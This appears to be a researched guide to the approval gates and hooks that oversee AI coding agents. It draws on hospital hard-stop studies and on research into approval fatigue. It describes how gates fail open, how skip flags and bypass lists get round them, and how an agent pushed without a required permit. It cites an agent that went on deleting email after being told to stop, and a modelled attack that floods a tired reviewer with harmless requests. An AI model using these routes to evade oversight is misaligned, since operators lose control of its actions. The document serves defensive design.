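When a gate fails and lets an action through, only the agent's normal permission rules still apply. In Claude Code, a mistyped path to the hook's script is enough to cause this. An error notice appears, but a tired operator may not read it, and every command then runs as if the hook didn't exist. A programmer can also cause this by following the usual convention that a program exits with code 1 to signal failure. By default, Claude Code treats code 1 as a fault in the hook and carries on, and it blocks the action only if the code is 2.

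Time limits can also let an action past a gate. Copilot stops a hook after 30 seconds unless the operator sets a different limit. At the default limit, a hook that runs a two-minute test suite will time out every time and block nothing. It would be safer for the hook to look up a result that the test server has already recorded, which takes a moment. GitHub also lets the action go ahead when a hook that an administrator installed as company policy times out, reasoning that a slow or unreachable hook should not silently stop people's work.

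Even when a hook answers correctly, the command it was meant to stop can still run if the harness does not support that answer. A hook can sometimes return "ask" to refer a decision to a person. When Copilot runs in the cloud, where nobody is available to answer, it treats "ask" as a refusal. In May 2026 Codex did not yet support "ask", so it marked the hook as failed and ran the command. An operator who moved a hook unchanged from Copilot in the cloud to Codex could therefore have allowed commands that were previously blocked.

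Installing unrelated software can also change what happens when a hook fails. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, a program for running scripts, some Claude Code hooks block the action when they fail. If the operator later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hooks let the action proceed when they fail, unless the operator has explicitly chosen a setting.

Failing closed is the better choice when the action is hard to reverse, such as deleting files, publishing a report or sending a password to another machine. Waiting until morning does little harm in comparison. Failing open is fine for a formatting check. A gate that fails closed also has to be reliable, because people work around barriers that often stop them for no good reason, as hospital staff have done.

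### Keeping the key with the gate

A hook that inspects commands must recognise every form of a forbidden action. Credential confinement avoids this problem because only the gate holds the password or key for the action, so the agent cannot act without going through the gate. Stack Overflow's *From capabilities to responsibilities* describes a design for agents that move money or change important records. The agent can read what it needs, but it can change things only by submitting a structured proposal. A separate program checks the proposal against written limits and carries out the action if it is within them.

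In the article's example, an AI insurance agent may quote for properties worth up to £10 million. When it proposes a quote for a £15 million property, the program rejects the proposal and sends it to a senior underwriter, who never has to review the £2 million cases. Because the model can only make proposals, the limit applies however confident the model is, and even if it ignores its instructions or follows a malicious one hidden in a document.

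The running example needs a simpler setup. The operator can give the agent a login that can push to branches but not to the main code, and keep the deployment password on a server that deploys only merged code. Without that password, the agent can't deploy, whether it tries the usual command or writes its own program. This fails if the agent runs under the operator's own account, because it can then usually read whatever the operator's programs can read, including saved logins.

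The design requires someone to write the limits and keep them up to date, and it makes each action take longer. Badly chosen limits either flood the operator with exceptions or hide the ones that matter. The article recommends the approach only where the harm from a wrong action would far outweigh the burden of the controls. It offers no measurements, so its case rests on the argument that an agent can't use a key it doesn't have. That argument is strong for the agent, but the design protects operators from their own lapses only if they don't keep a second copy of the key within easy reach.

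### The off switch

Gates can malfunction and block legitimate work, so each needs a way to turn it off. A tired person is likely to choose the easiest way to do so. How easy a gate is to disable is therefore as much a part of its design as the condition it checks.

In Claude Code, one line in a settings file disables all hooks, but an operator cannot pause a single hook while keeping it in the configuration. An operator annoyed by a slow formatting hook can either delete that hook's entry or switch off every hook, including the one that looks for passwords. GitHub's suggested uses for the equivalent Copilot setting include checking whether a hook is causing a fault and pausing hooks during sensitive work, such as work on release branches or with secrets. Some hooks may well get in the way of that work, but that is also when the operator's five duties matter most.

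Skip flags such as `--no-verify` have the advantage of turning off a gate for only one action, but they take a second to type and usually leave no record of their use. Agents can type them too, and some published skills instruct them to. A standing exception does more damage over time, because it exempts a person or a program permanently. For example, Mergify, a tool that merges pull requests automatically, conflicts with GitHub's own merge queue. Its makers prefer that customers turn off GitHub's rule on the affected branches, but customers can instead add Mergify permanently to the rule's bypass list. Either choice may be sound when it is made, but the exception stays in force after people have forgotten the reason for it, and every merge through the exempt tool bypasses the protection that rule provided. An expiry date on each exception would at least force someone to reconsider it.

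Both companies offer hooks that ordinary settings can't disable. In Copilot, these policy hooks are files that only the computer's administrator account can change. This is a modest barrier for an operator working alone, who knows the administrator password, but it means that changing a hook takes a separate, deliberate step rather than a one-line edit. It also stops an agent that runs without administrator rights from changing the hooks. Claude Code can also run a hook when a settings file changes during a session and block the change, which protects the gates from an agent that edits its own configuration.

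A stronger gate requires a second person's approval. GitHub can require someone other than the author of the latest push to approve it, and can require a named owner to approve changes to particular files. If those files include the ones that define the tests and the gates, no one can weaken a gate alone. The colleague doesn't need to be an expert, but does need to be awake and to ask why the gate has to be removed that night.

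A person without colleagues can use a delay instead. If a request made at 1 a.m. to disable a gate takes effect at 9 a.m., the person can cancel it after resting. One simple way to create a delay is to work from an account without administrator rights and keep the administrator's login on a device at the office. Nobody appears to have measured how much this helps operators of AI agents. The main drawback is that eight hours is far too long in an emergency, so any gate that is slow to disable also needs a fast, narrow way to undo damage.

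### One permit gate, ten rounds of repair

Christopher Meiklejohn builds Zabriskie, an app where music fans chat during concerts, with Claude as his programmer. In *Memory Isn't Learning* (March 2026), he described how Claude saved a note after each failure and then repeated the failure. One bug happened five times. He concluded that notes don't change behaviour and built a gate.

Each pull request now needed a permit, a file with the scope and risk of the change and a pointer to evidence that the tests had passed. A server check failed any pull request without one. The instruction file included this rule in bold: "Do not treat the permit as optional paperwork." An agent read and acknowledged the rule, then pushed without a permit. Meiklejohn responded by expanding the instruction file.

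Next he added a local hook to block any push without a permit, but someone had to run an installer in each clone of the project first. Agents had no reason to run it, because it did nothing for their task. He then added an installer for the installer. Three more pull requests arrived with missing or broken permits, or with permits that passed locally and failed on the server because the hook had checked the working copy.

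Three more faults turned up in a single pull request of 23 commits meant to strengthen the gate. When the permit check failed, the server still ran all the other tests, even though the change couldn't merge. The local hook wrote fresh evidence before each push but didn't check whether the new file was part of the push, so the server received stale evidence. A repair then made the hook reject any push while there were uncommitted changes. Since the hook itself created such a change every time, nobody could push anything. Meiklejohn counts ten cycles of the gate in three weeks, including the first version.

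The app later failed even though the gate had worked. An agent added an animation to the chat in a way that broke a basic rule of React, the software library that draws the app's pages. The pull request had a valid permit and had passed its tests, but the tests covered the page only while it was loading. Once loading finished, the page crashed and went blank for everyone, during a concert. Undoing the change through a pull request would have meant waiting about ten minutes for the permit gate and the tests, so Meiklejohn bypassed them and restored an earlier version directly at the company that hosts the app.

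He calls his gate a sign, not a bar. That seems right for the instruction file and the optional hook, but too harsh for the server check, which he says failed pull requests without permits from the start. Much of the later work went into getting agents to satisfy the server check before they pushed. This saves time, but the server check is what protects the main code. If he had kept the required check only on the server, he would have had more failed pull requests but fewer faults in the gate.

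The outage had a different cause. The gate required evidence that the tests had passed, but the tests didn't detect a blank page. He added a product test that fails whenever the page reports an uncaught error. A better permit would not have replaced that test. A quick route for emergencies could also be narrow. The gate could allow a return to a version that ran safely last week without rerunning the tests, because that version has already passed the gate, while still blocking anything new. This works only if the old version can still read the data.

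Meiklejohn's account covers one developer's small project, and he wrote most of it on the night of the outage. It is useful for its detail about upkeep. Claude wrote most of the repairs, in a new session each time, and Meiklejohn approved them. He admits that he read them as though a sentence in a file were the same as a constraint in the system, and that each repair felt like progress. An operator who adds a gate to avoid one duty must then maintain the gate, and should probably prefer a dull, ready-made one.

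### Whether the answer controls the action

Many gates wait for a person to click Approve or Reject. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied 6,003 public designs for n8n, a service for building automated processes by linking steps on a screen, and found that relatively few included such gates. The presence of a gate proves only that the process pauses for a person's decision. The way the builder connected the steps determines what happens after the click.

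Deng, Lu and colleagues tested this directly in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (November 2026). They set up the same situation twice with the same proposed action, answered Approve once and Reject once, and then checked what had changed in the system rather than relying on the agent's report. They applied the method to language models, agent frameworks and public n8n workflows.

| What they tested | Rejected action happened anyway | Approved action left undone |
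|---|---|---|
| Three language models, 300 paired cases | 0 of 300 | 7 of 300 |
| CrewAI, a framework for running agents, after a pause | 0 of 672 | 336 of 672 |
| Public n8n workflows | 4 of 59 | Excluded from the comparison |

GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 each handled 100 customer-service cases, such as cancelling an order, and never carried out an action that the user had refused. They also respected refusals in a smaller set of cases where the researchers added pressure, such as an urgent shipping deadline. This seems to conflict with the behavior of the agent that kept deleting Summer Yue's email after she told it to stop. One possible reason for the difference is that Deng and colleagues gave the models the complete history of each case, while Yue's agent had been through compaction. The seven unfinished approvals were mostly cases where the model asked for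 permission again or lost track of one of several approved tasks.

The n8n failures came from ordinary wiring errors. Three workflows requested approval and then continued without checking the answer. One sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production, and the third published a post on social media. The fourth workflow sent rejected items down a separate path, but that path recorded their status as "Approved". The researchers fixed the fault by changing that word to "Pending". All four workflows passed an inspection that only checked whether a gate was present. They would also have behaved correctly for anyone who tested them by choosing Approve.

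Four in 59 workflows is 6.8%, but with so few workflows the plausible range is about 3% to 16%. The researchers also picked workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so even that range doesn't describe n8n as a whole. CrewAI's 672 approvals came from 42 tasks repeated under different conditions, so the results don't show that its users lose half of what they approve. CrewAI did have a repeatable fault, however. It saved the person's approval, but after certain kinds of pause it resumed without the approved step on its task list. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through.

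Failing to carry out an approved action can do harm when that action is itself a safeguard. In Google's Agent Development Kit, another framework, the researchers approved two parallel requests in one combined reply, and the framework carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks they tried, with each of the three models. If an operator had approved a backup and a deletion together, the framework might have deleted the data without making the backup.

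Another failure occurred because the account balance changed after the user's approval. In tests with a banking system, a user approved a transfer on condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, but another payment then used up the reserve. The Agno framework still made the transfer in all four cases where the user had approved it, because it did not check the condition again. A gate that protects a limit has to check that limit at the moment of action.

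Deng and colleagues also ran two trivial programs for comparison. One refused everything, and so prevented all 100 forbidden actions and completed none of the 100 approved ones. The other did everything, with the opposite result. Each would get a perfect score from someone who tried only one answer. Whoever builds a gate therefore has to test it with both, and look at the effect instead of the message on the screen. For the merge gate, an hour of testing in the daytime would cover the following cases:

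| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A harmless change that passes every test | Merges |
| A change with a test that is certain to fail | Refused |
| A fix that exists on disk but is not in the commit | Refused |
| A condition that skips the required test | Refused |
| The test server switched off | Refused |
| A failing change, merged from the administrator's own account | Refused |
| A return to last week's version | Goes through quickly |

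Anthropic suggests testing a Claude Code hook that is set to block on failure by deliberately leaving its script out of the folder and asking the agent to list some files. The harness should block the request. The tests need repeating whenever the agent is updated or its settings change, because either can leave a gate in place that no longer blocks anything.

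## What hard stops did in hospitals

Testing a gate with both answers shows whether it works when it is built, but not how people behave after it has been blocking them for months. Hospitals have measured this far better than anyone working with AI, because their software has been flagging doses and blocking drug orders for decades. None of the studies below recorded how tired the staff were, so they show what gates do in busy jobs with night shifts, but not how fatigue changes the effect.

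Hospital alerts come in three strengths. A passive alert displays information and requires no response, and a soft stop lets the user continue after giving a reason. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents the action or allows it only if a third party overrides the block.

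### Barcodes at the bedside

A drug passes from the doctor who orders it to the pharmacist who supplies it and the nurse who gives it. Errors at the last step are the least likely to be intercepted, since nobody comes after the nurse. Barcode medication administration adds a check at that point. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, describe how it is meant to work:

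1. The nurse scans a staff badge to log in, fetches the drug, and compares its label with the patient's electronic medication record.
2. The nurse scans the barcode on the drug's package.
3. The nurse scans the barcode on the patient's wristband.
4. The software compares the scans with the doctor's order to confirm the patient, drug, dose, route (by mouth or by injection, for example) and time.
5. If everything matches, the nurse gives the drug and records it. If something doesn't match, an alert sounds or appears on the screen, and the nurse either corrects the error or overrides the alert and enters a reason.

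This is a soft stop by Powers and colleagues' definition, because nurses can override it themselves. It resembles a merge gate that users can skip only if they give an explanation. The share of US hospitals that scan at the bedside rose from 1.5% in 2002 to 92.6% in 2016, according to *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*.

The best-known measurement comes from *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010). Observers at an academic medical centre watched staff give 14,041 doses on wards before and after the introduction of bar-code scanning together with an electronic medication record.

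| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving a drug, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
| Errors of that kind that could have caused harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in copying orders to the medication record | 6.1% | 0% |

Doses given at the wrong time also fell, by 27%, though potential harm from bad timing did not change significantly. The study had no randomised control group, and it counted potential harm, not injured patients. The copying errors in the last row of the table disappeared because orders now reached the record electronically and nobody had to copy them, so scanning played no part. Removing a step altogether, when an operator can, is better than adding a check to it.

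*An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* (Barakat and Franklin, 2020) compared two similar surgical wards in a British hospital, one with barcode scanning and one without. Drug rounds appeared to take about as long on both wards. Nurses checked the identity of 74% of patients on the ward without scanners, and the rate was higher on the ward with scanners.

### A hard stop on two drugs

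Patients who take warfarin, which slows blood clotting, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists telephoned any clinician who prescribed the two together, but some clinicians kept doing it. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the randomised trial that they and their colleagues ran to test whether software could work better than the calls.

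The trial began in August 2006 with nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, 95% of them resident doctors. For half of the clinicians, the ordering system blocked the second drug of the pair. The other half continued to receive telephone calls from pharmacists. The researchers called the alert "nearly" a hard stop because clinicians could get past it by telephoning the pharmacy or by stating in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

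The researchers counted a success whenever the clinician did not order the blocked drug again within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have set off the alert. The measure probably overstates the software's effect, since a pharmacist's call after ten minutes could not change the result. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then declined steadily, but the two groups still differed at the end.

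Clinicians could use the pneumonia exit on their own, but they did so for only seven alerts. They had to make a specific statement about the patient to use it, which may have discouraged casual use.

Every month the researchers also looked for patients who had gone without a drug they needed. They found four:

| Patient | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| First | The antibiotic came three days late |
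| Second, critically ill | Nobody prescribed the antibiotic needed to prevent an infection |
| Third | Warfarin came one day late |
| Fourth | Warfarin came three days late |

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months, about a month early, because it considered these delays too serious. At the outset, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the comparison group was ethical. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said the delays harmed none of the four patients. But the alert had involved only 52 patients in the group that received it. If all four were among those 52, about one in 13 had a needed drug delayed.

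The trial shows that a hard stop changes what clinicians order, but Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm. To find out, someone would have had to check the records of the patients who received both drugs and count how many bled.

The wording of the alert may have contributed to the delays. Clinicians who urgently needed the antibiotic were told to call the pharmacy, but those ordering warfarin were told only to discontinue the antibiotic, with no instructions for patients who needed both drugs. Clinicians may also have forgotten to return to refused orders, since people can forget what they intended to do later after an interruption.

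### Hard stops compared with warnings

Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of hard stops. Of the studies that measured whether staff did what the alert intended, more than three-quarters found an improvement, as did more than three-quarters of those that measured outcomes. Four studies compared hard stops with soft ones, and the hard stop worked better in three. In one of these, the hard stop saved significantly more money by preventing duplicate laboratory tests. In the fourth study, which tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient, the two kinds of alert worked about equally well.

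No study compared how often the two kinds of alert led to harm, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. This gap is serious because the main argument against hard stops is that they sometimes block the right action.

Three of the ten studies that examined users' experience reported poor acceptance. In one, staff had to state the purpose of a course of chemotherapy before they could finish a note. Some stopped using the template that contained the question, and documentation did not increase. In another, the researchers suspected that staff were typing false values to stay below the alert's threshold. In the third, doctors who faced a compulsory pain assessment often took the quickest way through, even when the resulting record contradicted itself. Where staff accepted hard stops, the researchers usually credited staff involvement in the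 design and quick responses to complaints. In one study, the researchers thought the alert was acceptable because it appeared so rarely.

A broader review from 2025, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covers 69 studies of prescribing alerts. Most of the alerts interrupted the user but were not hard stops. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing, and most of those that followed patients reported better outcomes. The review cites the four delays in the Pennsylvania trial as an exception. Another was in heart surgery, where surgical wound infections increased after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics. Both alerts enforced a rule that was sensible for most patients.

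### How nurses got around the scanner

Koppel and colleagues studied barcode systems at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 kinds of workaround and 31 probable causes.

In some workarounds, nurses skipped a step. They gave drugs without scanning the package or the patient, or relied on the scanner and did not read the label. Where policy required a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug, that nurse sometimes confirmed it without looking.

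In other cases staff scanned a barcode, but the scan did not verify what it was meant to. Staff printed extra copies of patients' wristbands and stuck them to doorjambs, supply cupboards and computer carts, or wore several on their sleeves. A nurse could then scan a copy while the patient was two rooms away. When a dose needed several packages, some nurses scanned one package several times, so the check would miss another package of the wrong strength. Others recorded a dose as taken before the patient had swallowed it.

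Many of the causes were in the equipment and how the hospital used it. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, or had to stay plugged in because their batteries failed. Nurses left these in the corridor and carried the scanner to the bed, where they could not see an alert on the cart's screen. If the pharmacy sent two 20-milligram tablets for a 40-milligram order, the scanner might accept only the barcode of a 40-milligram tablet. On some packages, the barcode was covered by a sticker reminding nurses to scan it. Patients also chewed or soaked their wristbands.

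Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the drugs they recorded and 4.2% of patient checks. The table shows some of the reasons they gave but leaves out others, such as partial doses and packages with unusual barcodes.

| Reason recorded | Drug overrides | Patient overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Would not scan, no cause given | 24,620 | 318 |
| Barcode missing or unreadable | 5,062 | 3,631 |
| Flat battery or other equipment failure | 575 | 1,334 |
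| Scanning slower or harder than other methods | 35 | 12 |
| Scanning seen as unnecessary | 3 | 1 |
| All overrides with a usable reason | 31,772 | 6,035 |

The same system also prevented errors. Over a later twelve-month period, 23,828 alerts at these four hospitals apparently led a nurse to change the drug or the patient instead of overriding. That is about 2,000 a month, compared with nearly 38,000 overrides in the month studied. Nurses therefore seem to have overridden roughly 19 alerts for every error the system caught, though the ratio is imprecise because the periods differ.

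### Whether staff defeated the gate or the gate did not fit the work

These results could mean that the check was sound and the staff undermined it. Someone who wears six patients' barcodes on one sleeve knows that scanning a wristband is meant to confirm the patient's identity, so in Reason's terms this is a violation. Koppel and colleagues attribute most workarounds to attempts to save time. The override records do little to refute this reading, because the nurses supplied the reasons themselves and "would not scan" is the easiest one to enter after making little effort to scan.

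The other explanation, which Koppel and colleagues favour, is that the hospitals installed a check that nurses often could not complete while doing their jobs. They found no malice in any of the workarounds, and they doubt that repeating the rules or adding new ones would help. They argue that, with rare exceptions, "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it".

On the first reading, that staff simply disliked the check, repairing the equipment would change little. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the systems and to hospital policy reduced several of the workarounds, which supports the second reading, at least for those cases. No repair would stop some workarounds, such as leaving a sleeping patient's wristband unscanned, because the nurse is weighing the rule against the patient's comfort. Better technology has not removed the problem. Kuitunen, Laakkonen and colleagues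 (2025) still find unusable barcodes, interruptions and a poor fit with nurses' work in *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies.

The second reading is also more useful to an operator who works alone. Someone who keeps skipping their own gate at 1 a.m. learns little from concluding that they lack discipline, but they can fix a gate that takes eleven minutes because it runs every test in the project.

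### Applying the results to an operator's gates

Every gate on an action that could become urgent needs a legitimate emergency path that covers each kind of emergency. An operator may have a quick way to restore last week's version but none to release a security fix while someone is exploiting the fault. The Pennsylvania clinicians could call a pharmacist, who knew the drugs and was not the person asking for the exception. An operator working alone has no such person to call, so the path has to be narrow enough to be safe without a second opinion.

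An emergency path does not help when people forget about the blocked action. The Pennsylvania researchers found the four delays because they searched for them every month, and a solo operator has no team to do that. A gate could instead keep a list of everything it has refused and show the unresolved items the next morning. Most of the actions an operator's gates block can wait until then, so those gates can block more readily than a hospital's can.

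*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* draws on disguised observation of nurses in four Dutch hospitals and treats workarounds as essential evidence for designing software that fits the work. An operator can collect similar evidence about a gate by requiring a short reason for each skipped check and reading the reasons once a month. A check that accounts for most of the skips probably needs repair.

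Such a record shows honest overrides, but a scan of a copied wristband appears in it as a perfect match. The equivalent in software is a test that somebody has edited until it passes. Koppel and colleagues learned about the copied wristbands by watching nurses and talking to them, and an operator would similarly have to read a few of the tests that passed. A gate with no honest way to override it probably makes this problem worse, because a person in a hurry will use whatever workaround remains.

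The barcode results apply only to duties that have a reference answer. By the time a nurse scans a drug, a doctor has usually specified the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and the software only has to compare. If the doctor ordered the wrong drug, the scan will still confirm it. The operator's tests and backups have a similar reference. A catalogue can show whether a cited article exists, but there is no reference answer for whether the article supports the sentence that cites it or whether the report's argument is sound. For those two checks, a hard stop could only make the operator declare that they had done them. The doctors who clicked through the compulsory pain assessment show that such a declaration can mean little.

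## How often to ask a person for approval

Some decisions need a person's judgment because software has no reference answer to check them against. Agents usually ask for it with an approval prompt, where the operator clicks Allow or Deny. A tired operator can click Allow without reading the request, so the reliability of this gate depends on how attentive they are when the prompt appears. More frequent prompts give the operator more chances to catch a dangerous action, but may leave less attention for each request.

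### What a 93% approval rate can show

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users click by reflex.

An approval rate alone can't establish that, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 70 of them are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 93%. Someone who refused 70 requests at random would also approve 93%, but would stop only about five of the bad ones. Similarly, the rise to 97% could mean that users have become careless or that agents now propose fewer bad actions.

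Separating these explanations requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

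The testers were not working on their own projects, and people guarding their own files may catch the dangerous command more often. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, so fatigue may not have caused the whole fall. Even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the dangerous command, so most of the problem existed before they had much chance to tire.

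People probably catch more threats when they expect them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game, played 40,000 times, in which people judged an agent's proposed commands. Players caught about two-thirds of the threats, although some prompts left out context they needed. Players were presumably looking for threats, unlike an operator who has approved 200 harmless commands.

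Software practitioners describe the same decline in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another, with three hours to deliver some work, planned to read nothing and ship it if it ran.

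Frequent requests also lead many people to remove the gate. Anthropic says 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that in 80 of them (28%) the user had approved all actions automatically. The two shares are similar, so they don't show that skipping the prompts made damage more likely.

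### Repeated alerts and long queues

Medical alerts raise the same problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 1.6 million alerts shown to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Most were reminders about recommended care, such as a due vaccination, and the rest were drug warnings. Accepting an alert meant acting on its advice, so a clinician who accepts fewer alerts is like an operator who clicks Allow more often, because both are ignoring possible problems.

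The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about a fifth of them. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were about 30% less likely to accept each one. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats.

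Contrary to what Ancker and colleagues expected, clinicians who saw more patients did not ignore more alerts, and responses to six newly introduced reminders generally did not fade over the following months. The one clear decline was for a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This suggests that people stop responding because too many alerts arrive at once and tell them nothing new, and not simply because they have worked a lot or have been seeing the same alert for a long time.

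The study compared clinicians with one another and did not vary the number of alerts experimentally. Nobody checked which of the ignored alerts deserved a response, so some of the low acceptance may have been good judgement. Timing could also have lowered acceptance, because the reminders generally appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a record for another purpose.

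Repeated requests are therefore the first ones to cut. If the agent runs the same test command forty times in an evening, the fortieth request contains no more information than the second and makes the operator more used to clicking Allow.

### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns the trade-off into a calculation. A program gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold run automatically, and the others go to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance that they stop a dangerous action they are asked about, is

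```
r(l) = max(0.2, 1 - 0.02 × max(0, l - C))
```

where l is the number of requests already reviewed and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer makes no errors until l passes C. Each further request then lowers reliability by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, this gives:

| Requests already reviewed | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | 100% |
| 35 | 80% |
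| 50 | 50% |
| 65 or more | 20% |

Danger can get through in two ways. The program may give a dangerous action a low score and let it run, or a worn-out reviewer may approve it. A higher threshold makes the first error more common and the second less so. Turan tried different thresholds on 125 sample actions, with these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when asking about everything |
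|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, asking about 80 of the 125 actions was safer than asking about all of them. The other 45 requests lengthen the queue, but the reviewer is only 20% reliable by then, so the last 45 places get only as much scrutiny as the first nine. Harmless requests also take some of the early places and push dangerous ones towards the back.

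Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make it harmful to ask about everything, so the calculation shows only what follows if people tire this way. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic found that testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. If real reviewers are that unreliable from the start, asking them less often can improve their performance, but it will still be poor.

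An operator should not copy the 64% either. Turan chose difficult examples, and he labeled 83 of the 125 as needing approval or blocking. In an ordinary session, where nearly every action is harmless, the safest share would probably be much smaller. The table also shows that capacity matters more than the threshold. Cutting capacity from 50 to 10 raises the danger let through from 22% to 56%, even with the best threshold for each. If tiredness lowers capacity, which seems likely, then moving a risky decision to the morning will do more good than adjusting the number of prompts at night.

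The same assumptions imply that an attacker who can influence the agent could get a malicious action approved by making the agent propose a long run of harmless ones first. In the model, when the program requested approval for about 88% of routine actions, a run of 50 routine actions was enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it requested approval for about 26%, the attack began to work only at about 100 routine actions.

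*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a separate simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. The ranking of the policies changed with the assumed strength of that effect. The paper concludes, more cautiously than Turan, that fewer prompts help only if the remaining prompts are the important ones.

### An experiment with standing rules

One way to ask less often is to let people decide in advance. In August 2026, Yan ran a preregistered experiment on this, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The assigned task required 11, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

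One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model had already allowed 8 actions and left each participant to decide the other 10, which included all 7 that went beyond the task. Members of the third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data.

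| | Approval of every action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (plausible range 8 to 32 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

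The rules did little because most of them left the decision until the participant was asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 actions beyond the task that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and 15 ran automatically. Some participants also changed their minds. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" for similar actions in a questionnaire before the task, but later wrote an "ask" rule and received a request. They approved the request in 24 of those cases.

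Fatigue is a poor explanation for the high approval rate in this group, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and people with standing rules saw fewer requests than those asked about every action. Yan can't say why people with standing rules approved more, but writing the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The comparison between the other two groups also doesn't fit well with the idea that fewer prompts improve attention. Both groups faced the same seven questionable actions, and removing eight harmless requests did not lead people to refuse more of the questionable ones. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone.

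The application first assigned people to the three groups at random, but Yan later recruited 19 more people for the standing-rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the 94 people recruited originally, the gap between standing rules and approval of every action was 25 points, so the later recruits did not create it. A more serious limitation is that the study involved no real money or messages. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task had not asked for but many travellers would welcome.

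An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the request arrives, when the operator may be tired. Someone who writes "ask before publishing" at noon has made no decision about publishing, and may have to make it at 1 a.m. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so operators can't tell whether the rules are working from how in charge they feel.

### Sorting actions by what can be undone

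A standing rule reduces the load only if it settles something. It is easier to settle a question in advance when the rule depends on whether the action can be undone and how much harm it could do. Anthropic sorts actions roughly this way to decide which ones its automatic check should examine. Reading and searching files go ahead, because they change nothing. So do edits inside the project folder, since version control keeps the earlier text. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder get a closer look. The same division can determine when to interrupt a person:

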